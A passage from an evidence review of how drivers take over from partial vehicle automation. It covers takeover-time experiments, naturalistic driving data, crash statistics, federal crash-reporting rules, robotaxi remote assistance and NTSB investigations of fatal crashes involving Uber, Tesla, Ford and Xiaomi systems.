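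This 40-second figure is compatible with the two or three seconds reported in other studies because they measure different things. A driver may start to steer after three seconds and still be steering badly after 30. Nearly all the time budgets in the review are much shorter than 40 seconds, so drivers who meet a hazard at the end of one must deal with it before their steering has settled. Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might count as the "comfortable transition time" that American guidance then expected of Level 3 systems. That seems reasonable for a planned handover, such as the approach to a motorway exit, but drivers will not have that long when the car's sensors detect an obstacle seven seconds away.

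In the second drive, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, so comparing the two drives can't separate the effects of distraction and surprise. Either or both may explain why drivers steered worse in the second drive.

### Looking at the hazard and hitting it

All the takeovers described so far began with an alarm or with the automation switching off. At Level 2 the driver has to notice the problem herself, and one safeguard is to make her keep her eyes on the road and her hands on the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. Of the 76 drivers in two of those experiments, 21 (28%) drove into an object they were looking at.

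Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed those 76 drives second by second. Participants supervised a real Volvo from the driver's seat for 30 minutes as it followed another car around a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The automation was partly faked with the help of a safety driver in the back seat, so it could work almost perfectly until the researchers wanted it to fail. The participants knew that they had to watch the road throughout and that the car might not react to an object in its lane.

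Then the road went over a crest, and an object, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car, came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved aside when the participant's car was about three seconds from the object. The Volvo did not brake or give any warning.

In the last two seconds, all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than the others and to act later, if they acted at all. About a third of them never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered.

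The researchers required 30 of the participants to keep their hands on the wheel, and reminded them if they let go. Nine of the 30 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who had no such requirement (26%). This is no evidence that the requirement prevented crashes, and holding the wheel didn't make people steer sooner either.

Trust did separate the groups. After the drive, Pipkorn and colleagues asked participants how far they had trusted the car to handle the object. All 21 who crashed reported high trust, and almost all of them said they had expected the car to act. None of the 26 participants with low trust crashed. On this account, a driver who sees an obstacle getting closer would normally brake or steer, but one who believes the car is about to do so waits a little longer, with only three seconds available to respond.

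The explanation is plausible, but drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just driven into an inflatable car has a reason to say "I thought it would stop", and someone who has just steered round it may feel in hindsight that she never trusted the automation. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the link as an association. Trust alone also did not determine who hit the object, since 25 people with high trust avoided it.

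A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), supports the same conclusion without relying on people's memories. Drivers using a hands-off Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than they did when driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. The study found no consistent sign that they had looked at the hazards later, so the delay seems to have come between seeing and acting.

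The review's takeover times don't apply here because they were all counted from an alarm. An alarm attracts the driver's eyes and also signals that the car will not deal with the problem, which the drivers on the Swedish track had failed to grasp. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have made those drivers respond earlier, but they did not test one.

### Tests of remedies

Better alarms are the easiest remedy to test. In one experiment from the review, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request alone, 2.23 seconds to a sound, and 1.88 seconds to a visual signal combined with vibration. Adding sound to that combination did not make responses any faster. The time saved is useful, since a car at 120 km/h travels about 17 metres in half a second, but drivers' response times in the same experiment typically differed by more than half a second.

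Some designers split the alarm into two stages, a warning to get ready and then a request to act. Liang and colleagues describe a study of the gap between them, in which drivers did well with seven seconds and preferred it. With nine seconds, drivers turned more of their attention back to what they had been doing. The warning therefore has to come close enough to the request for people to take it seriously.

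In the Volvo experiments, a researcher in the back seat watched each driver's glances and triggered a reminder to pay attention when the driver looked away for too long or too often. Victor and colleagues found that these reminders effectively kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet more than a quarter of the drivers crashed. The reminders may have been more useful for identifying drivers at risk of crashing than for preventing crashes. Drivers who were slow to look up after a reminder were more likely to crash later, so a car could perhaps withdraw the automation when a driver responds slowly.

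Requiring hands on the wheel may also help in some cases. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which the system required this only of drivers who had ignored visual reminders. These drivers were better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers already holding the wheel can feel a steering fault and resist it, but they cannot feel an obstacle ahead.

Camera-based driver monitoring can be used to decide who controls the car, as well as to issue reminders. In the Leeds experiment, the automation switched off if the driver looked away for ten seconds. By the third switch-off, about half the drivers had learnt to keep their heads and eyes pointing forwards. But such a system hands over the car just when the driver is not looking. *Adaptive automation* sets out the reverse arrangement, in which the person drives and the automation steps in when she is distracted.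 She stays in practice, and the machine monitors her. The drawback is that she has to do the driving, which she may have bought the automation to avoid.

A camera also measures the wrong thing if the problem is what the driver expects. An earlier analysis of the Volvo drives found that most of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, which a camera could detect. But an unusually fixed stare at the centre of the road was also a sign of danger, and a simple monitor would probably rate such a driver as highly attentive. Liang and colleagues seem undecided about how mature the technology is. In one passage of their review they describe measures of visual attention as ready for use in cars, but in a table they rate the evidence for them as still emerging.

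Training had disappointing results on the Swedish track. Sixteen of the 76 drivers received written instructions and the other 60 attended a classroom session, with examples of situations where they would have to step in. The lesson about objects in the lane closely matched the test. A driver can evidently know that a system sometimes misses objects and still expect it to detect the one ahead after half an hour without mistakes. However, there was no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some crashes.

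The Delft team proposes fitting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. Both buffers are based on what participants said they would have liked. A driver with a predicted takeover time of two seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one with a prediction of five would get 10.3. As it stands, the rule gives some slower drivers less warning than faster ones. A driver with a prediction of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a prediction of 3.1 would get only 8.4.

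Liang and colleagues found that the rule came closer to drivers' stated preferences than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. The gain is modest and was apparently measured on the same drivers whose answers had produced the rule, and no participant drove with the rule. Preference is also a weak target because drivers may misjudge whether they had enough time.

There is also a physical limit, because a 10.3-second warning at 100 km/h requires the car to recognise the problem about 286 metres away. The researchers accept that their rule can't help when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. It would be most useful for limits a car can foresee from a map, such as the end of the approved stretch of motorway, but those are already the easier cases.

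### What the laboratory leaves out

Experiments are good at comparisons. If researchers randomly assign drivers to a five-second or a seven-second warning and stage the same crash for both groups, a large enough difference in their driving probably comes from the warning. Applying the absolute numbers from a simulator to a commuter is much riskier.

Participants in these experiments expect to be asked to take over. In Delft, they practised takeovers for ten minutes and then received nine requests, each within a minute of a new start. The researchers randomised the exact moment, but they could hardly have left anyone in doubt that a request was coming. Participants in the 2013 experiment had less reason to expect one, because each faced a single emergency and had heard the system praised beforehand, but they had learnt what the alarm looked and sounded like on the same visit. People who expect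 a request presumably respond faster than people who have forgotten that one might come, so simulator times are more likely to be too short than too long.

Repetition adds to the problem. The Leeds drivers were taking part in their third study of automation in the same simulator, and many of them quickly learnt to keep the system switched on, which shows how readily people adapt to an experiment's rules. Some of this learning would carry over to a real car, which might be an argument for regular practice. But an owner who has to take over from the car twice a year will not get nine practice runs in an afternoon.

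The effect of the missing danger is harder to predict. A participant who can't be hurt may look up later or swerve more freely than she would on a real motorway. She may also try harder than usual because researchers are watching her. The test track is more realistic because the car and the speed are real, but participants there had a researcher and a safety driver behind them and an inflatable obstacle in front. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. Pipkorn and colleagues doubt that anyone could make the situation much more realistic without putting people at risk.

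Small samples also provide little evidence about rare disasters. The Delft design allowed for 513 takeovers, and none ended in a crash. By the rule of three, 513 independent takeovers without a crash would rule out crash rates above about one in 170, but these takeovers weren't independent, because the same 57 people produced them all. The experiment could not have distinguished perfect safety from a rate of one crash in 170 takeovers, which would be intolerable on public roads.

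Above all, no experiment here reproduces months of use without trouble. Among the drives with a stated length, the longest uninterrupted automated drive before an emergency was half an hour, on the Swedish track. That was enough for more than a quarter of the drivers to wait for the car to stop when it wasn't going to. To test someone like the commuter, who has had the system for a year and never needed to intervene, a researcher would have to pay each participant for about 200 uneventful drives to observe one takeover.

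## What drivers do with these systems on real roads

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and recorders in cars that people use for ordinary journeys and leave them there for weeks or months. This captures the long, uneventful stretches that experiments lack, and researchers don't have to pay people for drives they would make anyway. But they can't stage a crash or decide at random who uses the automation and when. Emergencies are also so rare that most of these studies measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands.

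### Attention while the system is on

Drivers started secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when a Level 2 system was on than when it was available but off. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) report this in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, which analysed four sets of naturalistic recordings. But drivers choose when to switch a system on. If they do so mostly on quiet roads, where they might also reach for a phone when driving by hand, some of the extra distraction is due to the road.

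*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, on free-flowing highways. As soon as they switched it on, they looked down and at the centre console more, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Mackworth's volunteers lost concentration gradually over a session, so drivers who relax at once are probably showing trust or habit rather than fatigue.

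Drivers can become less attentive after weeks of using partial automation. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, describes a month-long study of 20 drivers. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. People presumably do this very rarely when driving manually, so even a modest amount with Pilot Assist would produce a large ratio.

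Two later month-long studies appear in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. In the first, 29 volunteers drove Volvos in three groups, with different versions of the software. One group spent more than 30% of its time with the automation distracted, and was about as likely to do other things in the first fortnight as in the second. The researchers couldn't say whether the software explained the differences between groups. (Some press reports turned the figure into "30 percent more" distraction, which is a different claim.)

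For the second study, IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. If the driver seemed inattentive, the car gave a reminder, then stronger warnings and finally an emergency slowdown. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and this mostly prevented the stronger warnings, according to Malay Mail (2024). David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argued that such a system trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, which a driver can do without knowing what is happening ahead.

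IIHS also rates the safeguards that makers build into these systems. Motor1's *IIHS* reports that nearly all of the 14 makers it covered received poor ratings for driver monitoring. The ratings measure how well a system's design guards against misuse. A poor rating is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't measure how often the car crashes.

Partial automation systems differ in how they respond when the driver turns the wheel slightly. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering. IIHS favours the first approach in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of owners. A driver who can correct the car without switching off the system has more reason to keep steering. But owners' survey answers are weaker evidence than recordings of what they do.

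### The moment of taking over

Most takeovers on real roads are undramatic. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves to build a statistical model of where they looked and for how long. The model reproduces the glance pattern across drivers, which gives researchers a baseline for recognising abnormal glance behaviour before a handover.

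For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a much larger collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About two-thirds involve a factory-fitted system, and the rest involve openpilot, driving software that owners can add to their cars. The researchers set aside turns, deliberate lane changes and stops at lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car.

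In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged, often without a takeover request.

The researchers then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so these figures don't show that drivers made matters worse. But the most dangerous moment often comes just after the system has stopped driving, so a count of crashes "with the automation on" could miss some that follow a handover.

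Wang and Zhou also tested what prompts drivers to step in. They fitted a formula to the way people braked after taking over. Its main input is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second when the gap is 50 metres, and 0.5 when it is 10. They then used the formula to simulate one second of human driving while the automation was in control. Takeovers were more likely when looming had grown beyond what the simulated human would have allowed. Drivers apparently step in when the car brakes later than they would, which requires them to be watching.

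These drivers seem more alert than those on the Swedish track who waited for the car to stop. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an MIT analysis of 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, was similarly encouraging, concluding that drivers maintained "functional vigilance". Reviewers identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether drivers had anticipated or responded to them in time. But so many tricky situations also suggest that the system gave drivers plenty of reasons to stay alert. Koopman's model predicts good supervision while failures are common and trouble as they become rarer.

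A more basic limitation is that both collections start from takeovers, so they may miss drivers who should have taken over but didn't. Wang and Zhou's recordings also include no video of the driver, and owners who add recording equipment and share the results are probably keener than most.

Users of Tesla's newer system report that supervising it takes effort. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a system that usually performs the whole journey while the driver monitors it. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), one driver described watching both the traffic and the car as "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another, who had monitored aircraft systems, reported "always looking for it to make a mistake". Some drivers certainly are this attentive, but one whose attention had drifted might give an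 interviewer the same answer.

### Does distraction lead to more crashes?

Makers can accept everything above about distraction and still argue that their systems save lives. People driving by hand also look at their phones, and when they do, nothing else is steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver misses one hazard in ten when driving alone and three in ten when using automation. If the car handles 99 hazards out of 100 by itself, and its failures are unrelated to the driver's, the two together miss only three in a thousand, compared with 100 in a thousand for the more attentive driver alone.

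The argument is sound if its assumptions hold. But cars tend to fail at unusual hazards, which drivers may also struggle to recognise, and the drivers on the Swedish track hit objects they were looking at. Researchers have to count crashes to find out whether the car makes up for the driver's inattention.

Insurers hold some of the best crash counts. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares claims for cars with and without particular features. In an early bulletin, HLDI interpreted the evidence on Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as showing that it was preventing crashes, but called for more research. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reports that on the 2017–18 Nissan Rogue, the system was associated with 1% fewer collision claims and 12% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The sample was just under 9,000 insured vehicle years (one car insured for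 one year), and neither difference was statistically significant.

Later results were less favourable. IIHS reports that claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for 2017–19 Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but that adding adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist brought no further benefit. Automatic braking leaves the person driving and acts only in an emergency, so it largely avoids the handover problem.

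Claims records don't show what type of road a crash happened on, according to Automotive Dive, so they mix motorway crashes, which the system might have prevented, with bumps on residential streets, where the driver had probably switched it off. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore also used police crash reports for Nissan and BMW cars. A system that keeps the car centred in its lane should, in theory, prevent side-swipes and stop cars running off the road, but IIHS found little evidence that it did.

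A null result like this doesn't prove that the systems have no effect. Adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances and fewer lane changes, but distraction may have cancelled out the benefit. Owners may also have used the systems too little for any effect to show. The cars in the studies date from 2013 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the newest hands-free systems. The burden of proof is still on anyone who claims a large benefit.

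### Reading a maker's safety figures

For years, Tesla has published the average distance between crashes with its automation on and compared it with the much shorter average for American driving in general. This comparison can mislead even if the figures are accurate, because drivers use automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In the hypothetical example below, automation makes driving 50% more dangerous on both kinds of road.

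| Invented numbers | Crashes per million miles, motorway | Crashes per million miles, city | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |
| With automation | 1.5 | 6.0 | 90% | 1.95 |

Overall, the automated miles appear 37% safer. A fair comparison would have to look at motorways and city streets separately.

The age of the car also matters, because a new car probably has automatic emergency braking, while the national average includes many older cars that don't. The Rogue results suggest that some of a new car's advantage comes from that feature and would remain if the driver never used the automation. People who buy expensive new cars may also crash less in anything they drive. And drivers may switch the system off in heavy rain, so the hardest miles count as manual ones.

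Finally, crash comparisons depend on what counts as a crash. If a maker counts only crashes that set off an airbag and compares them with a national total that includes minor collisions, its cars will look safer whether or not the automation prevents crashes. The maker also has to count crashes that happen soon after a driver takes over, because that is when Wang and Zhou found the smallest safety margins.

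General Motors makes a more modest argument based on driver monitoring. Super Cruise uses a small camera on the steering column to follow the driver's head and eyes, and gives escalating alerts if she stops paying attention. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) presents this monitoring as encouraging better habits even when Super Cruise is off. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing Super Cruise users with similar drivers who had no such camera.

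Researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors (GM) collected data from thousands of cars for *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues). They mainly examined how often, when and where people used the system, along with "surrogate" measures that stand in for crashes. Nearly 750,000 Super Cruise vehicles were on the road by August 2026, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026), so there should now be enough driving to study crashes directly. Studying them is more urgent because GM plans to let drivers look away from the road from 2028.

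### What the federal crash reports can show

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. For a Level 2 car, the company must report the crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". Companies with Level 3 to 5 systems must also report crashes that end in a tow-away, and many that only damage property.

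NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30-second window as allowing for handovers and for drivers' confusion about who is in control. The window is long enough to include crashes in which the driver takes over a second before impact. But drivers in the Leeds simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over, so the window may miss a few crashes to which the handover contributed.

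NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened the crash-reporting rules from June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline made companies keep staff available at weekends, while officials often didn't follow up for several days. Companies no longer have to report every minor crash of a Level 3 to 5 vehicle, and usually only one company reports each crash. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules alone.

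The totals also can't show which systems are safer. NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on Levels 3 to 5, although millions of cars already have Level 2 and there are far fewer driverless vehicles. Companies have to report much milder crashes for the higher levels, and those vehicles usually record and transmit detailed data. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may hear of a crash only if the owner mentions it and says the system was on, so a company that collects better data can look worse.

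Most importantly, the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. A company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has half the crash rate of one with 20 crashes in 5 million, but the public file would show only the crash counts. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. It regards the order as an early warning of possible defects and says it can request mileage when it investigates. This is a reasonable way to find defects, but outsiders can't check a manufacturer's claim that its cars are safer than average.

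The order also excludes near misses, so it doesn't capture cases where a driver takes over just in time to avoid a crash. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the description of a crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, two of the most useful entries for studying handovers.

### Taking the driver out

Google gave up on handover before most of this evidence existed. In 2012 it let employees use self-driving prototypes for the freeway part of their commutes. They had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were filming them. Google later described one who turned round to look for a laptop in the back seat while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour. The company concluded that people trust a working system too quickly to be a reliable backup, and took on the harder engineering task of building cars that would never need a passenger to take over.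 It published no counts of such lapses, so the trial is only anecdotal evidence.

Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, but people still help them remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports their answers. When a car can't proceed or is unsure how to, a remote worker looks at the situation and gives advice or approval, while the car generally keeps control of the steering and brakes. Tesla is an exception because its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

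None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars need help. Waymo was the only one to use staff outside America, including in the Philippines. These overseas staff make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one.

The companies that gave figures for communication delays reported one-way averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave none. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. Markey's office regards the difference as a serious risk, citing research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. There is no comparable threshold for giving advice. If the car has stopped, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters, because a person needs seconds to understand the scene. It could matter if the car is still moving and the picture is out of date.

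Remote help removes much of the time pressure from the handover problem. Cars with remote help are often designed to pull over and wait if they can't reach a remote worker. But the car must detect that it needs help, so the remote worker won't be alerted to a failure the car misses.

The remote worker can make mistakes too, since she joins partway through and sees only what the car sends her. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Yet his report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car's check and the worker's can therefore both fail, though one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

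Remote staff may also get bored, depending on how many requests for help they receive, which the companies have not disclosed. Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request took one minute, they could answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. Near that limit, staff would have little time to think and might start approving whatever the car proposed. If requests are much rarer, staff spend most of their shifts waiting, like Bainbridge's operators, although answering a call is easier than having to spot the fault oneself.

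## What crash investigations found

Crash investigators start with cases in which a driver should have taken control but did nothing or acted too late. A collection of takeovers may leave these cases out. In the United States, the fullest reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes but can't enforce them. Its investigators compare data from the car's computers, often recorded five times a second, with video, phone records and interviews.

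In four of the five crashes described here, the person at the wheel got no useful warning of what the car was about to hit. Only the driver in the last crash, in China, got a request to act with enough time to respond.

### Tempe, March 2018

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

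| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision, holds off braking, gives no alarm | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
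| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control when the wheel turns | Steers left |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

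Uber had designed the software to stay silent between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited for one second. During that second, it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid a crash after that within set braking limits, it would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber therefore relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency without alerting her when one began. The alarm left her 0.2 seconds to respond, while the average takeover time in the experiments was 2.72 seconds.

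The driver could have seen the pedestrian without an alarm. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculates that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. But her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

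About 19 minutes before the crash, during the same drive, an alert signaled that the system was disengaging, and she took control without difficulty three seconds later. This is a single comparison, and the earlier event was not an emergency, but it suggests that she could still respond to an alarm after she had largely stopped watching the road.

The unmodified Volvo might have avoided the pedestrian or hit them at a lower speed. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its own system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. If the driver did not respond, automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.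 Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a standard car, which either missed the dummy or slowed substantially.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, the kind of relaxation Koopman warns against. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

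The board recommended that NHTSA require every company testing such cars to submit a safety assessment, and that it evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed the company's plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and it asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second operator back in the car. It also added a camera system that sends an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

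### Mountain View, March 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in California with his Tesla's Autopilot on. The car steered out of its lane into the paved wedge where the motorway splits and hit the end of a concrete barrier at just over 70 miles per hour. He died of his injuries. The NTSB's official account is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

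The car began to move left about six seconds before impact. Once out of its lane, it no longer had a vehicle ahead to follow, so it accelerated towards the 75 miles per hour Huang had set. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes activated, because Tesla had not designed them to recognise this kind of barrier. Huang neither braked nor steered. A game was running on his phone, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for about six seconds.

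The NTSB found that the crash's probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore area because of its limitations, and Huang failing to respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too heavily on the system. The board added that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had made his inattention easier. Tesla then judged attention mainly by the force of a driver's hands on the wheel, a method that the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls inadequate.

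The crash was worse because the crash attenuator, a collapsible cushion in front of the barrier, had been damaged in an earlier collision and nobody had replaced it. Huang would probably have survived if it had been working, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

The board issued nine recommendations to regulators, technology companies and the motor industry (CollisionWeek, *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems*, 2020). The first was to expand the government's new-car tests of systems that avoid forward collisions, and NHTSA (2020) responded to it that June. Others called for phones that lock distracting functions while their owners drive. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a commentary on the findings, instead emphasises the interface between driver and car, and calls for minimum legal requirements for its design.

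### San Antonio and Philadelphia, early 2024

By 2024, some carmakers had replaced steering-wheel sensors with cameras that follow the driver's eyes. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved motorways, uses such a camera. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars within eight days of each other, killing three people. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered in either crash.

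At motorway speeds, Ford was relying almost entirely on the driver to avoid a stopped car. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors have detected it. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can act at higher speeds, but only when radar and camera together give the highest level of confidence. Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect that level of confidence for a stationary car at high speed in the dark. Its manual covers several limitations, but not specifically this one.

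In San Antonio, Texas, a 44-year-old man following directions to a charging station at 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. The monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again eight seconds before. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds. After the second alert, he looked back and forth between the road and the navigation screen. In the last five seconds, each glance at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds. He looked at the road for a total of only 0.4 seconds according to one figure in the report, and about a second according to another.

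During those five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive. Ford had set it to alert drivers after they looked away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and look away again, watching the road about 4% of the time without triggering an alert.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The Ford was traveling at about 72. One driver had stopped in the left lane to help another whose car had broken down. At the Ford's speed, the shape of the road let its driver, a 23-year-old woman, see the stopped cars for at most five seconds before reaching them. She may have had less time, because another car was ahead of her until it swerved around them. At 45 miles per hour, she would have had up to 7.9 seconds.

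The Ford's recorder shows that the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably the one that swerved, until 1.8 seconds before impact. It registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of zero, when emergency braking required a score of five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators couldn't establish whether it sounded.

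Again, the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, recording with high confidence that she was looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. But a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, in line with the road. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit.

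In both cases, the board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this to distraction, probably by the navigation system, arising from overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed as contributing factors the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position, which may have been partly due to its driver being very drunk. In Philadelphia, the board blamed distraction and alcohol, the effects of which were possibly made worse by cannabis, and listed speeding as a contributing factor. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use hands-free automation so far above the speed limit.

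The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short glances away over a longer period and distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in front of it. It also wanted Ford to keep emergency braking, which drivers could switch off, on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It said NHTSA should require effective driver monitoring and a proper record of what partial automation was doing before a crash.

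### Tongling, March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire. Three university students died. The car had been driving at 116 km/h on Xiaomi's Level 2 system, and roadworks had closed the lane ahead.

According to data that Xiaomi released three days later, the car alerted the driver nearly eight minutes before the crash because her hands were off the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. By the next second she had taken over and was steering and braking. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

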